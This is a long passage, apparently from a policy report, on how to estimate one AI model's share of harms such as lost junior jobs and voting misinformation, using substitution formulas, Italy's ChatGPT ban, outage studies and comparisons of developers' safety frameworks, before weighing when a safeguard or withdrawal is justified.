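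Knowing which firms adopted AI is still not enough to measure its effect on jobs, because firms choose whether to adopt it. Meng and Chen's study of young workers cites one paper in which junior hiring slowed at firms that adopted AI, and another in which firms adopting Copilot, a coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers. A growing firm may buy AI tools and also hire graduates, while a struggling one may buy the tools to spend less on graduates. In either case, researchers comparing adopters with other firms could mistake the effect of the firm's financial condition for the effect of AI.

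Employers could solve much of this problem by introducing AI in a random order. A company with 40 offices might give an AI assistant to ten randomly chosen offices each quarter. Researchers could then compare junior hiring in offices that had the assistant with hiring in those still waiting, and interest rates or a poor year for graduates would affect both groups about equally. The experiment would miss decisions that head office made for the whole company, such as halving its graduate intake, and any jobs lost at competitors. The comparison would end when the last ten offices got the assistant, so a company that recruits graduates once a year would need to leave more time between groups.

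## Working out how much of an effect one model causes

The payroll data suggest that AI has reduced hiring of young office workers, but even if it has, any one company's chatbot may not be responsible. A firm that stopped recruiting junior copywriters might have been using ChatGPT, Claude, a writing tool built on Gemini, or all three. Withdrawing one of them would bring back few jobs if the firm could switch to another within a week. A regulator considering withdrawal therefore needs to know how much that model adds to the effect, which is usually much less than the effect of the technology as a whole.

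### The technology, the developer and the version

The size of an effect depends on the counterfactual, the world with which the actual one is compared. The effect of the technology is the difference between the actual world and one without language models. For one developer's products, the comparison is with a world in which that developer offers none but its rivals still offer theirs. For one version, it is with a world in which people use the developer's previous version instead.

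Suppose 1,000 voters miss a registration deadline because chatbots gave them the wrong date. One company's chatbot answered 300 of them, and 240 of those would otherwise have got an equally wrong date from a rival's chatbot. Chatbots as a whole then account for up to 1,000 missed registrations, but the company's products account for only 60. If the company's newest version makes this mistake as often as the last one, the new version accounts for none of them, so going back to the old version would not help.

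Evidence about one of these effects can be useless for estimating another. The GPT-4o experiment compared two versions of the model and found the later one 3.5 points more persuasive. That result would support changing the newer version's training, but it doesn't show how much persuasion would stop if OpenAI closed ChatGPT. A complaint that gives only a model's family name may not identify which version caused the harm. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open-weight models, found customers using old and new versions side by side.

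### How much harm a withdrawal would avoid

A simple formula covers the voters' case and others like it:

harm avoided = total harm × the model's share × (1 − substitution rate)

The share is the proportion of the harm that comes through this model. The substitution rate is the proportion of the model's harm that would happen anyway because users moved to something else. With 1,000 units of harm, a 30% share and 80% substitution, withdrawal avoids 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 60 units, or 6% of the total. Other inputs give very different answers:

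| Model's share of the harm | Avoided at 95% substitution | Avoided at 80% substitution | Avoided at 20% substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 units | 10 units | 40 units |
| 30% | 15 units | 60 units | 240 units |
| 75% | 37.5 units | 150 units | 600 units |

A very large user base raises a model's share. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) cites a figure that ChatGPT had 77% of the traffic to the 60 most popular generative AI tools in April 2025. A distinctive feature lowers the substitution rate. If only one chatbot offers a certain kind of companion and people's attachment to it causes the harm, withdrawing that chatbot with a 5% share can avoid more harm than withdrawing one with a 30% share and close rivals (40 units compared with 15 in the table).

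A model's share of use is a poor substitute for its share of harm. Suppose voters ask 1,000 questions, 200 of them to a chatbot that gets a third wrong and 800 to rivals that get a tenth wrong. (Claude and ChatGPT had roughly these error rates in the largest audit before the 2026 midterms.) The less accurate chatbot handles 20% of the questions but gives about 67 of the 147 wrong answers, or 45%. If it closed and all its users moved to the rivals, the number of wrong answers would fall by about a third, to 100, because the rivals are more accurate.

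Withdrawing a model can also increase harm. If users of a well-guarded model moved to an open-weight model without safeguards and the harm per user rose by a fifth, the substitution rate would be 120%. For a model with a 30% share, the formula then gives −60 units, meaning withdrawal would add 60 units of harm.

### How readily users switch

Surveys and market data give a rough idea of how readily users would replace one model with another. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed chatbot users in late 2025 and found that 82.4% of 170 active users had used at least two chatbots in the previous six months. Most of the sample came from technology forums and professional networks, and about four-fifths used chatbots daily, so ordinary users are probably less ready to switch.

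Businesses seem more attached to one supplier. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of firms using several models has grown, but most still concentrate their use on one. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, found that price alone explained little about which models people used, and that people built habits and ways of working around the first model that solved their problem. In the small interview study *One Is Not Enough* (2026), one participant wouldn't leave Gemini for personal hobbies because it "knows I'm crazy about birds" and they would have to teach a new model.

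*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) also used OpenRouter data and found that some new models mostly took users from competitors, while others mostly brought in new users. This is only weak evidence that withdrawing a model of the second kind would avoid more harm, because people who weren't using a rival before may still look for one once they have got used to a chatbot and it disappears.

The substitution rate also depends on who is using the model and why. A propagandist who loses an account has a strong reason to find another model, and an employer who saves a salary by using a model has the motive and the money to switch. Substitution is therefore likely to be high for deliberate disinformation and job losses. It may be lower for someone who confides in a chatbot out of habit, or who asks it about an election only because it is already open.

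### Marginal risk and its misuse

Developers face a similar question about marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow, when they decide how many safeguards it needs. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models for misuses including disinformation. The assessor first describes the risk and the defences that exist without the model, then looks for evidence that the model increases the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar idea in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). It considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

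If a model writes fake news stories no better than those a propagandist can already produce with a word processor and cheap labour, blocking it achieves little. The first difficulty is choosing a baseline to compare the model with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the models available in some earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's current one. It also reports that, as of October 2025, the safety frameworks of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models.

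OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to reduce safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI (2026) has since said the framework remains the foundation of its approach. Meta's test was stricter about causation, since a model reached the critical threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without that model. Read literally, this test could place two equally dangerous models below the threshold, because the scenario could occur with either one alone.

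The formula for avoided harm shows how each developer can excuse its own model by pointing to its rivals. Suppose ten developers each account for 100 of 1,000 units of harm, and 80% of the harm from any one withdrawn model would shift to the others. Each developer could truthfully say that withdrawing its model would avoid only 20 units, or 2% of the total. These estimates add up to 200 units, but withdrawing all ten models could avoid up to 1,000, because users would have no rival to move to. Each estimate is correct, but together they leave 800 units of harm attributed to no developer.

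The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects to developers excusing their models on the grounds that each adds little risk, because ten companies each adding 1% a month together produce a 10% increase. One reader replied that when any of several developers could cause the same disaster, most of the risk comes with the first, so each later one does add little. The author accepted the point. The reply corrects the arithmetic but doesn't make the excuse valid, because every developer can describe itself as one of the later ones.

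*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if developers keep comparing new models with the riskiest ones already available, each may look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. If every release increased the harm by 2% and became the baseline for the next, the harm would double after 35 releases, though each report would show an increase of only 2%.

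Williams and colleagues add that a company's bad behaviour often still causes harm when a rival behaves just as badly. A company that weakens its protections against dangerous health advice exposes its own users, most of whom might never have tried the rival. They compare the company's legal position to that of the owners of five asbestos mines where the same person worked, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

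The right counterfactual depends on who is deciding. In the ten-developer example, a company acting alone should expect to avoid only 20 units, and would mislead the public if it promised 100. A regulator that can impose the same rule on all ten developers should use the larger total, because its decision also removes the alternatives.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Researchers can sometimes observe what happens when people lose access to a popular model. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, cutting off official access for about four weeks. Neither the users nor the researchers chose the date, so the ban is a natural experiment, an event that separates people into groups almost as a researcher might.

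Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italian users' activity, from four working days before the ban to four after it, with the change among users in Austria, France and Spain. Overall, the ban had no statistically significant effect on how likely a programmer was to produce something on a given day. Italians' daily probability of closing an "issue" (a recorded bug or task) did fall, by 0.45 percentage points against an average of 1.42%.

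Less experienced users, those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, seemed to do better without ChatGPT. Their daily probability of producing something rose by 1.9 percentage points from an average of about 23%, but this estimate barely met the loosest conventional standard of significance. There was stronger evidence that project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT may have been distracting beginners or giving them faulty code whose errors they couldn't recognise. Account age is a crude measure of experience, and models have become so much better at programming since 2023 that the finding is weak evidence of how they affect beginners now.

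Estimates from a single event can be fragile. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. That fall was only in finished software releases by users who listed an organisation on their profile, and those users' total activity did not change significantly. The later paper used a larger sample and different measures, and reported a small gain for beginners instead. An official who had cited the first paper in a decision about a ban would have been wrong about the direction of the effect for some of the people affected.

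Substitutes such as Claude, Google's Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot also remained available during the ban. Search and network data show that Italians' interest in tools for getting round national blocks jumped. The study therefore estimates the effect of withdrawing ChatGPT after some people have found substitutes. That is close to what a regulator considering a withdrawal needs to know, at least for the first week. But it doesn't measure how AI affects programmers, so finding no overall effect from the ban is not evidence that AI had no effect on them.

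A longer comparison can also cover the period after access returns. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared Italian developers with French and Portuguese ones week by week before, during and after Italy's ChatGPT ban. If losing ChatGPT caused a difference between the countries, that difference should shrink once the service comes back. A difference caused by an unrelated event in Italy need not follow the same dates.

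*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, used AI-text detectors and found that financial analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firms. The team's earlier paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to the technology fell about 9% relative to less exposed ones. That is a very large loss for a few weeks without one chatbot. Investors may have been reacting to the prospect of wider restrictions on AI, in which case the 9% doesn't measure ChatGPT's contribution.

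### What happens when a chatbot goes down

Outages are shorter than bans but more frequent, so researchers can average over many of them. Stock markets suit this method because they record trades to a fraction of a second. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that trading declined during ChatGPT outages, especially in shares of companies that had just released news. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, reported that volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages in 2023. The researchers concluded that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information, and that this made share prices more accurate in the long run.

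He used the same method to look for a harm, that small investors who consult the same chatbot tend to make the same mistakes. The study covered 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with American trading hours. For each of 2,340 stocks, He compared five-minute periods during an outage with the same times of day over the previous five trading days. During the outages, small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6%, prices became 9% less volatile, and the part of volatility common to the whole market fell by 27.5%. Stocks also moved together less, as expected if ChatGPT had been pushing investors in the same direction.

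WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a study in which small investors' trades began to match AI readings of the news almost as soon as ChatGPT was released, and the match weakened during its outages. This timing connects the effects to one product more closely than a comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations can. The researcher had no data on conversations or individual accounts, so the study doesn't show what any particular investor asked. He also notes that if some investors switched to other chatbots during an outage, the estimates understate the effect of AI as a whole.

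Outages can also show whether an effect is lost or only postponed. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, assembled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI and computing providers and compared it with public records of automated cryptocurrency trading. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of operators releasing new trading programs fell 33% below its usual level. Three days later it was 23% above that level, though the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no rebound. The estimated loss over all four days was about 15%. Programs already running traded as normal, so if they had been doing harm, switching off the model that helped write them would not have stopped it.

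People can also keep what they learned from a model. Wu cites a study in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months stayed faster during outages. An outage study would find no effect on these workers, even though the assistant had made them faster.

An outage differs from a withdrawal mainly in how long it lasts. People who expect ChatGPT back by the afternoon may wait instead of looking for a replacement, so outages probably understate long-run substitution. Outages also can't be used to study slow decisions, such as whether a firm takes on another trainee, because a few hours without a chatbot won't affect such decisions.

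One way to estimate substitution is to compare outages at one company with simultaneous outages at several. LeCompte reports in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* that Lu, Xu and Vulicevic classify failures of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini this way. Suppose ChatGPT normally had half of the use, and trading fell by 10% when all the major chatbots were down but by 2% when only ChatGPT was. If no users had switched, ChatGPT's outage should have reduced trading by 5%. The actual fall was 3 points smaller, which implies a substitution rate of about 60%.

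### Evidence that ties harm to one model

The developer's logs are usually the best evidence about a specific piece of disinformation. An investigator can use them to match a published article to the request, account and model version that produced it. A match proves that the model was used, but not that the operator would have failed without it. A court deciding who is responsible may need only the match, while a regulator predicting the effect of withdrawal also needs the substitution rate, which is how often operators would get the same result by other means.

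Marked outputs help investigators identify the model behind an article when they have no account to search. A developer can make a model favour certain word choices in a pattern that readers don't notice but software can detect, or attach a signed record of origin to an image file. Rewriting the text or taking a screenshot can remove the mark, and users of an open-weight model can often switch the marking off. Ordinary AI-text detectors, like those in the study of Italian analysts, estimate only whether somebody used AI, not which model they used. In that study, the evidence pointing to ChatGPT in particular came from the ban on it.

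Developers could measure many effects of a new version by releasing it in stages. Suppose a company gives the new version to a million randomly chosen users and leaves another million on the old one for a month. If 12% of the first group and 10% of the second then believe a false claim about postal voting, the new version has raised belief in the claim by 2 percentage points. If researchers only compared beliefs before and after the release, they could mistake the effect of a scandal for that of the new version, particularly near an election, when people start asking different questions. The company can also ask both versions the same questions, which is cheaper and shows how the answers changed, but not how people's beliefs did.

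To measure effects on hiring, a developer could randomly choose some business customers to receive a new feature a year before the rest. Some customers in the waiting group would buy a similar feature from a rival, so the experiment would not reliably measure AI's overall effect on jobs. It would still help a regulator decide whether to withdraw that one feature, because customers could also switch to rivals after a withdrawal.

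## Deciding whether the evidence justifies action

Even when a study isolates one model's effect, decision-makers still have to judge whether the effect is bad enough to act on. The size of a harm depends on how many people it affects, how severely and for how long. If 2,000 would-be trainee accountants each earned $5,000 a year less for four years, they would lose $40 million in total. Decision-makers also have to consider whether a harm is reversible. If a chatbot sent 2,000 voters to the wrong polling station, most would lose only an hour, but some would miss their chance to vote, which could not be corrected afterwards.

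It also matters who bears the harm, because a firm can save money on trainees while the trainees' careers stall. Finally, the decision-maker needs to know how likely the finding is to be right and what people would lose if the developer changed or withdrew the model.

### A decision rule

A simple rule combines most of these considerations. Act when:

probability that the finding is right × harm the measure would avoid > cost of the measure

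The estimate of avoided harm should already account for users who would switch to a rival, and the downsides of acting should include the benefits users would lose.

Suppose there is a 0.4 probability that a chatbot is causing a certain harm, and stopping it would avoid 50 units of harm. The expected benefit is 20 units, which justifies a safeguard with drawbacks of 15 units but not a withdrawal with drawbacks of 60. Dividing a measure's drawbacks by the avoidable harm gives the probability above which the measure is justified. This threshold is 15/50, or 0.3, for the safeguard. For the withdrawal it is 60/50, or 1.2, so withdrawal would be unjustified even if everyone were certain about the harm. A regulator with these figures should look for a measure with smaller drawbacks instead of commissioning another study.

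A safeguard usually prevents less harm than a withdrawal, because some harm gets past it. If this safeguard prevented only 30 of the 50 units, its expected benefit would be 12 and it would fail too.

The probability in the rule differs from statistical significance, which measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. When economists adjusted the payroll data for education, the decline among young workers was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, but AI may still have caused some of it, and that possibility could justify a measure with few downsides. Even a highly significant fall in hiring might leave a low probability that one company's chatbot was responsible.

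### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up gains and losses no matter whose they are. If a model saves 100 million people $1 each and costs 2,000 people $40,000 each, the net gain is $20 million. Many people would call that unfair, especially if the 2,000 received none of the savings. A decision-maker can give extra weight to large losses or to the losses of poorer people, but choosing the weights is a moral judgement that can't be settled with employment surveys.

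The rule also works badly for rights. In the largest audit before the 2026 midterms, chatbots failed to answer voting questions much more often in Spanish than in English. A company couldn't excuse this by showing that better Spanish answers would cost more than the lost votes were worth, because citizens have an equal right to vote. Rights can also count against acting, since withdrawing a chatbot because its lawful arguments are persuasive would restrict political speech and what users can read.

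The expected value is also the same for a 10% chance of losing 500 units and a certain loss of 50. Treating the two as equal may be reasonable if the harm is a few months' lost pay, which someone can make good later. If the harm is deaths, it makes sense to give up more than the expected loss to rule out the worst case. Some responses are also irreversible, so a developer should prefer a safeguard it can remove to a step it can't undo, such as destroying the model.

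### What OpenAI counts as grounds for action

In their published frameworks, developers mostly start from dangerous capabilities and check whether a model has them. OpenAI used to track persuasion as a risk in its framework and had said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025).

The revised version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion. To be tracked, a risk now has to meet five criteria:

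- There is a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- The outcome is "net new", so nobody could have achieved it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021, for example.
- The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

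OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of its problems needed society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI still exposes influence operations, but it no longer treats persuasiveness as a possible reason to hold back a model. The main obstacle seems to be the definition of severe harm. A forged document that tips a close election may kill nobody, and there is no agreed way to put a monetary value on the result. Persuasion fits some of the other criteria better, since experiments can measure it and a country can't easily rerun an election after discovering that voters were deceived.

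Fortune reported that some experts praised the revision's clearer risk categories while others were concerned. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, on the forum LessWrong, objected to dropping persuasion entirely. It also criticised the wider approach of defending only against threats OpenAI can describe in detail.

Manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU requirements. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks (cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may work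 better than testing before it.

That is reasonable for influence operations, which OpenAI often finds by investigating accounts. It is less convincing for the model's own persuasiveness, because researchers have already measured how much persuasiveness differed between two versions of GPT-4o.

OpenAI is more cautious about cyberattacks than about manipulation. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It was therefore prepared to treat the possibility of such capabilities as grounds for a response. It cannot apply the same standard to manipulation because it has no threshold for it. The company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’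 Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Neither framework lists job loss as a risk. The governance framework's definition of systemic risk includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "from a single incident". If 100,000 people each lost $20,000 in pay because of a model, the losses would total $2 billion but would not come from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" could perhaps cover mass unemployment, but the damage would also have to be immediate or beyond remedy, and governments can respond to gradual job losses.

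### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to add severe expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. The framework labels this threshold exploratory and gives no numbers for it, so an outsider couldn't say whether a chatbot that moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris would cross it.

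OpenAI has a way to measure such effects. Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments that randomly assign people to a comparison group without AI or to a model that steers them, explicitly or not, and then record their attitudes and behaviour. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation, so at least some of OpenAI's main competitors do not consider the risk too new to test for.

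If a model crossed Google DeepMind's threshold, the company could still release it after deciding that safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It could consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, how often similar misuse has happened, and whether rivals already offer equally capable models with weaker protections. That last factor lets each developer excuse a release by arguing that its own model adds little risk. The framework also aims at "balancing safety with innovation", so the benefits lost by acting count too, but it doesn't specify how much. It advises against very costly security for models that reach the manipulation threshold, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

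Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, pairs "Capability Thresholds" with "Required Safeguards". When a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic must strengthen its protections. Because the thresholds measure capability, a fall in graduate hiring would not trigger them, even if economists had convincingly traced it to Claude. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, gave Anthropic the highest mark for its safety framework, a B-minus. But it urged the company to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones and to reverse its retreat, in version 3.0 of the policy, from earlier commitments to pause.

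### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act, has the widest list of risks. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these developers must always assess the same four risks that OpenAI lists, including harmful manipulation. They must reduce and reassess any unacceptable risk until every risk they have identified is acceptable.

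Developers also have to look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives harm to democratic processes as an example. A developer could therefore assess chatbots' mistakes about voting under the Code even if nobody was manipulating voters. Job loss isn't one of the four compulsory risks, but a developer could include it as a harm to society. A developer that wanted to leave it out could argue that displacement is an ordinary effect of new technology.

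The main weakness is the word "acceptable", because developers write their own criteria for it. OpenAI's governance framework, which serves as its public summary for the Code, has no tiers for manipulation. Two companies could find the same effect on voters and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking its own rules.

These frameworks leave out jobs partly because they grew out of safety engineering. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, mainly to their life and physical integrity. Losing a traineeship is a harm, but hardly a safety hazard by that definition. The California policy review by Bommasani and colleagues likewise left out AI's effects on labour.

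### The case for acting before proof

Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, argues that the United States should regulate AI companions (chatbots that simulate friendship or romance) more like medicines. The paper describes three kinds of harm. Some bots encourage self-harm or sexually exploit minors. Many flatter users and pretend to have feelings to keep them talking. Children who confide in a bot that never disagrees may not learn to cope with disagreement from people.

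A company that wants to sell a new drug in America must first test it in the laboratory, on animals and in people, and persuade the Food and Drug Administration that it is safe and effective. Software faces such a test only if it is intended for medical use. Bernstein would apply the test to any product that affects health, whether or not its maker intends it to. Before launching an AI companion, a company would have to show that it stays within guardrails, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships.

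Millions of people already use these bots, so Bernstein considers recall more urgent than approval. The paper uses "recall" broadly, to include remote updates that change or disable a harmful feature, as carmakers now issue for connected vehicles. Many such recalls would be safeguards rather than withdrawals, because the product would stay on sale. Bernstein also counts proposed bans on companions for minors as recalls, because a company could bring back a redesigned product that met safety standards.

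Drug regulation offers some support for treating these decisions as temporary. More than a third of drug applications receive a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval. Most recalls of medical devices and cars are voluntary, but Bernstein argues that manufacturers cooperate because the regulator could force them to. No American agency has equivalent power over companion bots.

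The best argument for acting quickly is that delay also does harm. While researchers gather evidence, every user is in effect a test subject, and acting later may be harder. Adults who had formed relationships with companion bots were very distressed when companies released versions with altered personalities. As users become more dependent, the harm a measure would do, which the decision rule has to include, grows every year. Companies also can't easily act alone, because a less addictive bot may lose users to a more addictive one, so Bernstein wants the same rules for all of them.

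The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug has a stated purpose and dose, and the patient who risks the side effects also hopes to benefit. People use a general chatbot for homework, programming and loneliness, so evidence about one use is little help in judging the others. It would also be very hard to prove before launch that a companion chatbot doesn't displace human relationships, since the effect might take years to appear. The comparison works best for companion chatbots aimed at children, where regulators can define the product and the people at risk fairly narrowly. It is much weaker for disinformation, because the harm often falls on someone who never used the model.

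### The case for waiting

Early findings often change, as happened with findings about Italy's ChatGPT ban. A regulator that acts on the first result may remove something useful, and then nobody will be using it when better evidence arrives.

The benefits of AI companions are uncertain for the same reason as the harms. Bernstein cites a study of students who used the companion app Replika, in which 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The students reported this themselves, and some might have found help elsewhere. But if the app did help even a few of them this way, withdrawing it could lead to deaths. Other research Bernstein cites found some benefits from moderate use but more loneliness with heavy, long-term use. These findings support discouraging heavy use more than removing the product for everyone.

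*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, opposes banning chatbots for all minors. It recommends more research funding and narrower measures, such as rules for conversations in which a child expresses suicidal thoughts. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* calls for urgent intervention but acknowledges that studies of the harms are "just emerging".

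Supporters of early action can reply that waiting for proof could delay action indefinitely. Scientists are still debating whether social media harms children, long after most teenagers started using it, and the companies own much of the relevant data. Bommasani and colleagues take a similar view of AI policy, and would accept modelling, simulations and historical cases as evidence as well as observed harm. Those who prefer to wait can argue that if years of research on social media have not settled the question, the average effect may be small, or may vary so much between children that a single rule would be a mistake.

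### Is job loss a matter for labour policy?

Someone could accept all of Bernstein's argument and still deny that it applies to jobs. A companion that encourages self-harm has a defect its maker can try to fix, but a model that displaces copywriters may be doing what its customers pay for, and the copywriters lose income because clients save money. If a model saves clients $100 million a year and costs workers $40 million, withdrawing it would cost clients $100 million to save workers $40 million. A government could instead tax some of the gain and spend it on unemployment benefits, retraining or subsidies for firms that hire beginners, which could leave everyone better off than before.

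Labour policy also works regardless of which model caused the job losses. An unemployed copywriter needs the same help whether the former client uses Claude or Gemini, so the government doesn't have to wait for economists to work out how much each model contributed to the losses.

Displaced workers are better off only if the government actually compensates them, not merely if it could, and the legislature may never approve the payments. Money also doesn't fully replace a first job, where people learn skills they'll need for senior work. If firms stop training juniors in 2026, they may be short of experienced staff in 2036. Governments might therefore want to slow adoption while they prepare. But that would take rules for all developers or for employers, who could otherwise switch models.

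Some effects on employment come from faulty products. If a model used to screen CVs rejects qualified applicants because of their ethnicity, it is failing at its task, and the usual reasons for safeguards or withdrawal apply. The case for leaving effects on employment to labour policy is strong only when the model does the work well and employers use it lawfully.

### Acting while the evidence comes in

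A developer can add a safeguard before there is proof and remove it later if the finding turns out to be wrong. The safeguard in the earlier example costs 15 units and has a 0.4 probability of avoiding 50 units of harm. Suppose a one-year study would settle whether the finding is right, and 10 of the 50 units of harm and 3 of the 15 units of cost fall in that year.

| Choice | Net benefit if the finding is right | Net benefit if it is wrong | Expected net benefit |
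|---|---|---|---|
| Add the safeguard permanently | 50 − 15 = 35 | −15 | 5 |
| Wait a year, then add it if the finding is right | 40 − 12 = 28 | 0 | 11.2 |
| Add it now and remove it after a year if the finding is wrong | 50 − 15 = 35 | −3 | 12.2 |

Waiting is better here than a permanent safeguard, even though the latter passes the simple rule. The temporary safeguard is best because it is expected to avoid 4 units of harm in its first year at a cost of 3. If that year cost 5 units, waiting would be slightly better than the temporary safeguard.

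Few studies settle a question so clearly, and temporary rules tend to stay in place if nobody has to review them. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of proposed laws for Virginia's legislature, recommends reviewing the impact of legislation after it takes effect. Giving a safeguard to every user at once can make its effect hard to measure, because no users without it are left for comparison. Giving it to a random half of users first would avoid this problem, but would be hard to defend if the suspected harm were suicide.

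The argument is weaker for a temporary withdrawal. Businesses that built products on the model would face most of the cost in the first weeks, and many users would not return. A developer would therefore need much stronger evidence to suspend a general chatbot for a year than to add a link to official voting information.

### Who should decide

The developer has the usage data and can change a hosted model within hours. But it also earns money from the model, so it has an interest in a low estimate of the harm and a high estimate of the drawbacks of acting. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing the leadership's power to reject that advice. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a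 release independently of the executives. A review of that company's policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls its new governance section thin and notes that it still relies on internal judgement.

Competition makes a developer's promises less dependable. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their own danger thresholds, and that some cited what competitors might do. A company may sincerely, and perhaps correctly, believe that stopping alone would achieve little, but the public then can't rely on it to stop.

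Regulators don't lose revenue when a company withdraws a model, but they know less about the model than its developer does and usually depend on the developer for data. The European Commission has legal powers over the most capable models, but those powers don't establish whether a fall in hiring came from a chatbot or from interest rates. Officials are also biased toward caution, because the public will blame them for a death linked to a product they allowed but seldom for the benefits lost when they block one.

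It would make sense to divide the decision among developers, independent researchers and elected governments. Developers should be free to add inexpensive safeguards on weak evidence, since they can do so quickly and remove any that turn out to be mistaken. Independent researchers with access to the data should estimate the probability and size of the harm. Elected governments, which voters can remove, should make decisions that trade one group's losses against another's gains, such as how much unemployment to accept for cheaper services.

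Whoever decides should set the criteria before seeing the results. Ziosi and colleagues note that established risk management sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before analysing the risk. For example, a regulator could require chatbots to send voting questions to official websites if an independent audit finds that more than 2% of their answers could mislead a voter. In the October 2026 audit, the rate across seven chatbots was 5.9%. If that rule were already in place, the developers could dispute the audit's methods, but they couldn't decide afterwards that 5.9% was acceptable.

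## Choosing a safeguard, a restriction or a withdrawal, and carrying it out

A developer that has decided to act on evidence of harm can usually choose among several measures. O'Brien and colleagues sort them into five groups, roughly from mildest to strongest: limits on who may use a model, on how often they may use it, on its capabilities or features, and on what people may use it for, followed by shutdown. Developers can also retrain a model, return to an earlier version or label what it produces. O'Brien and colleagues had catastrophes in mind, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, and were unsure whether these measures would work against slower social harms. Some of the measures do help against disinformation, but almost none are suited to dealing with job losses.

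### Limits on users and frequency

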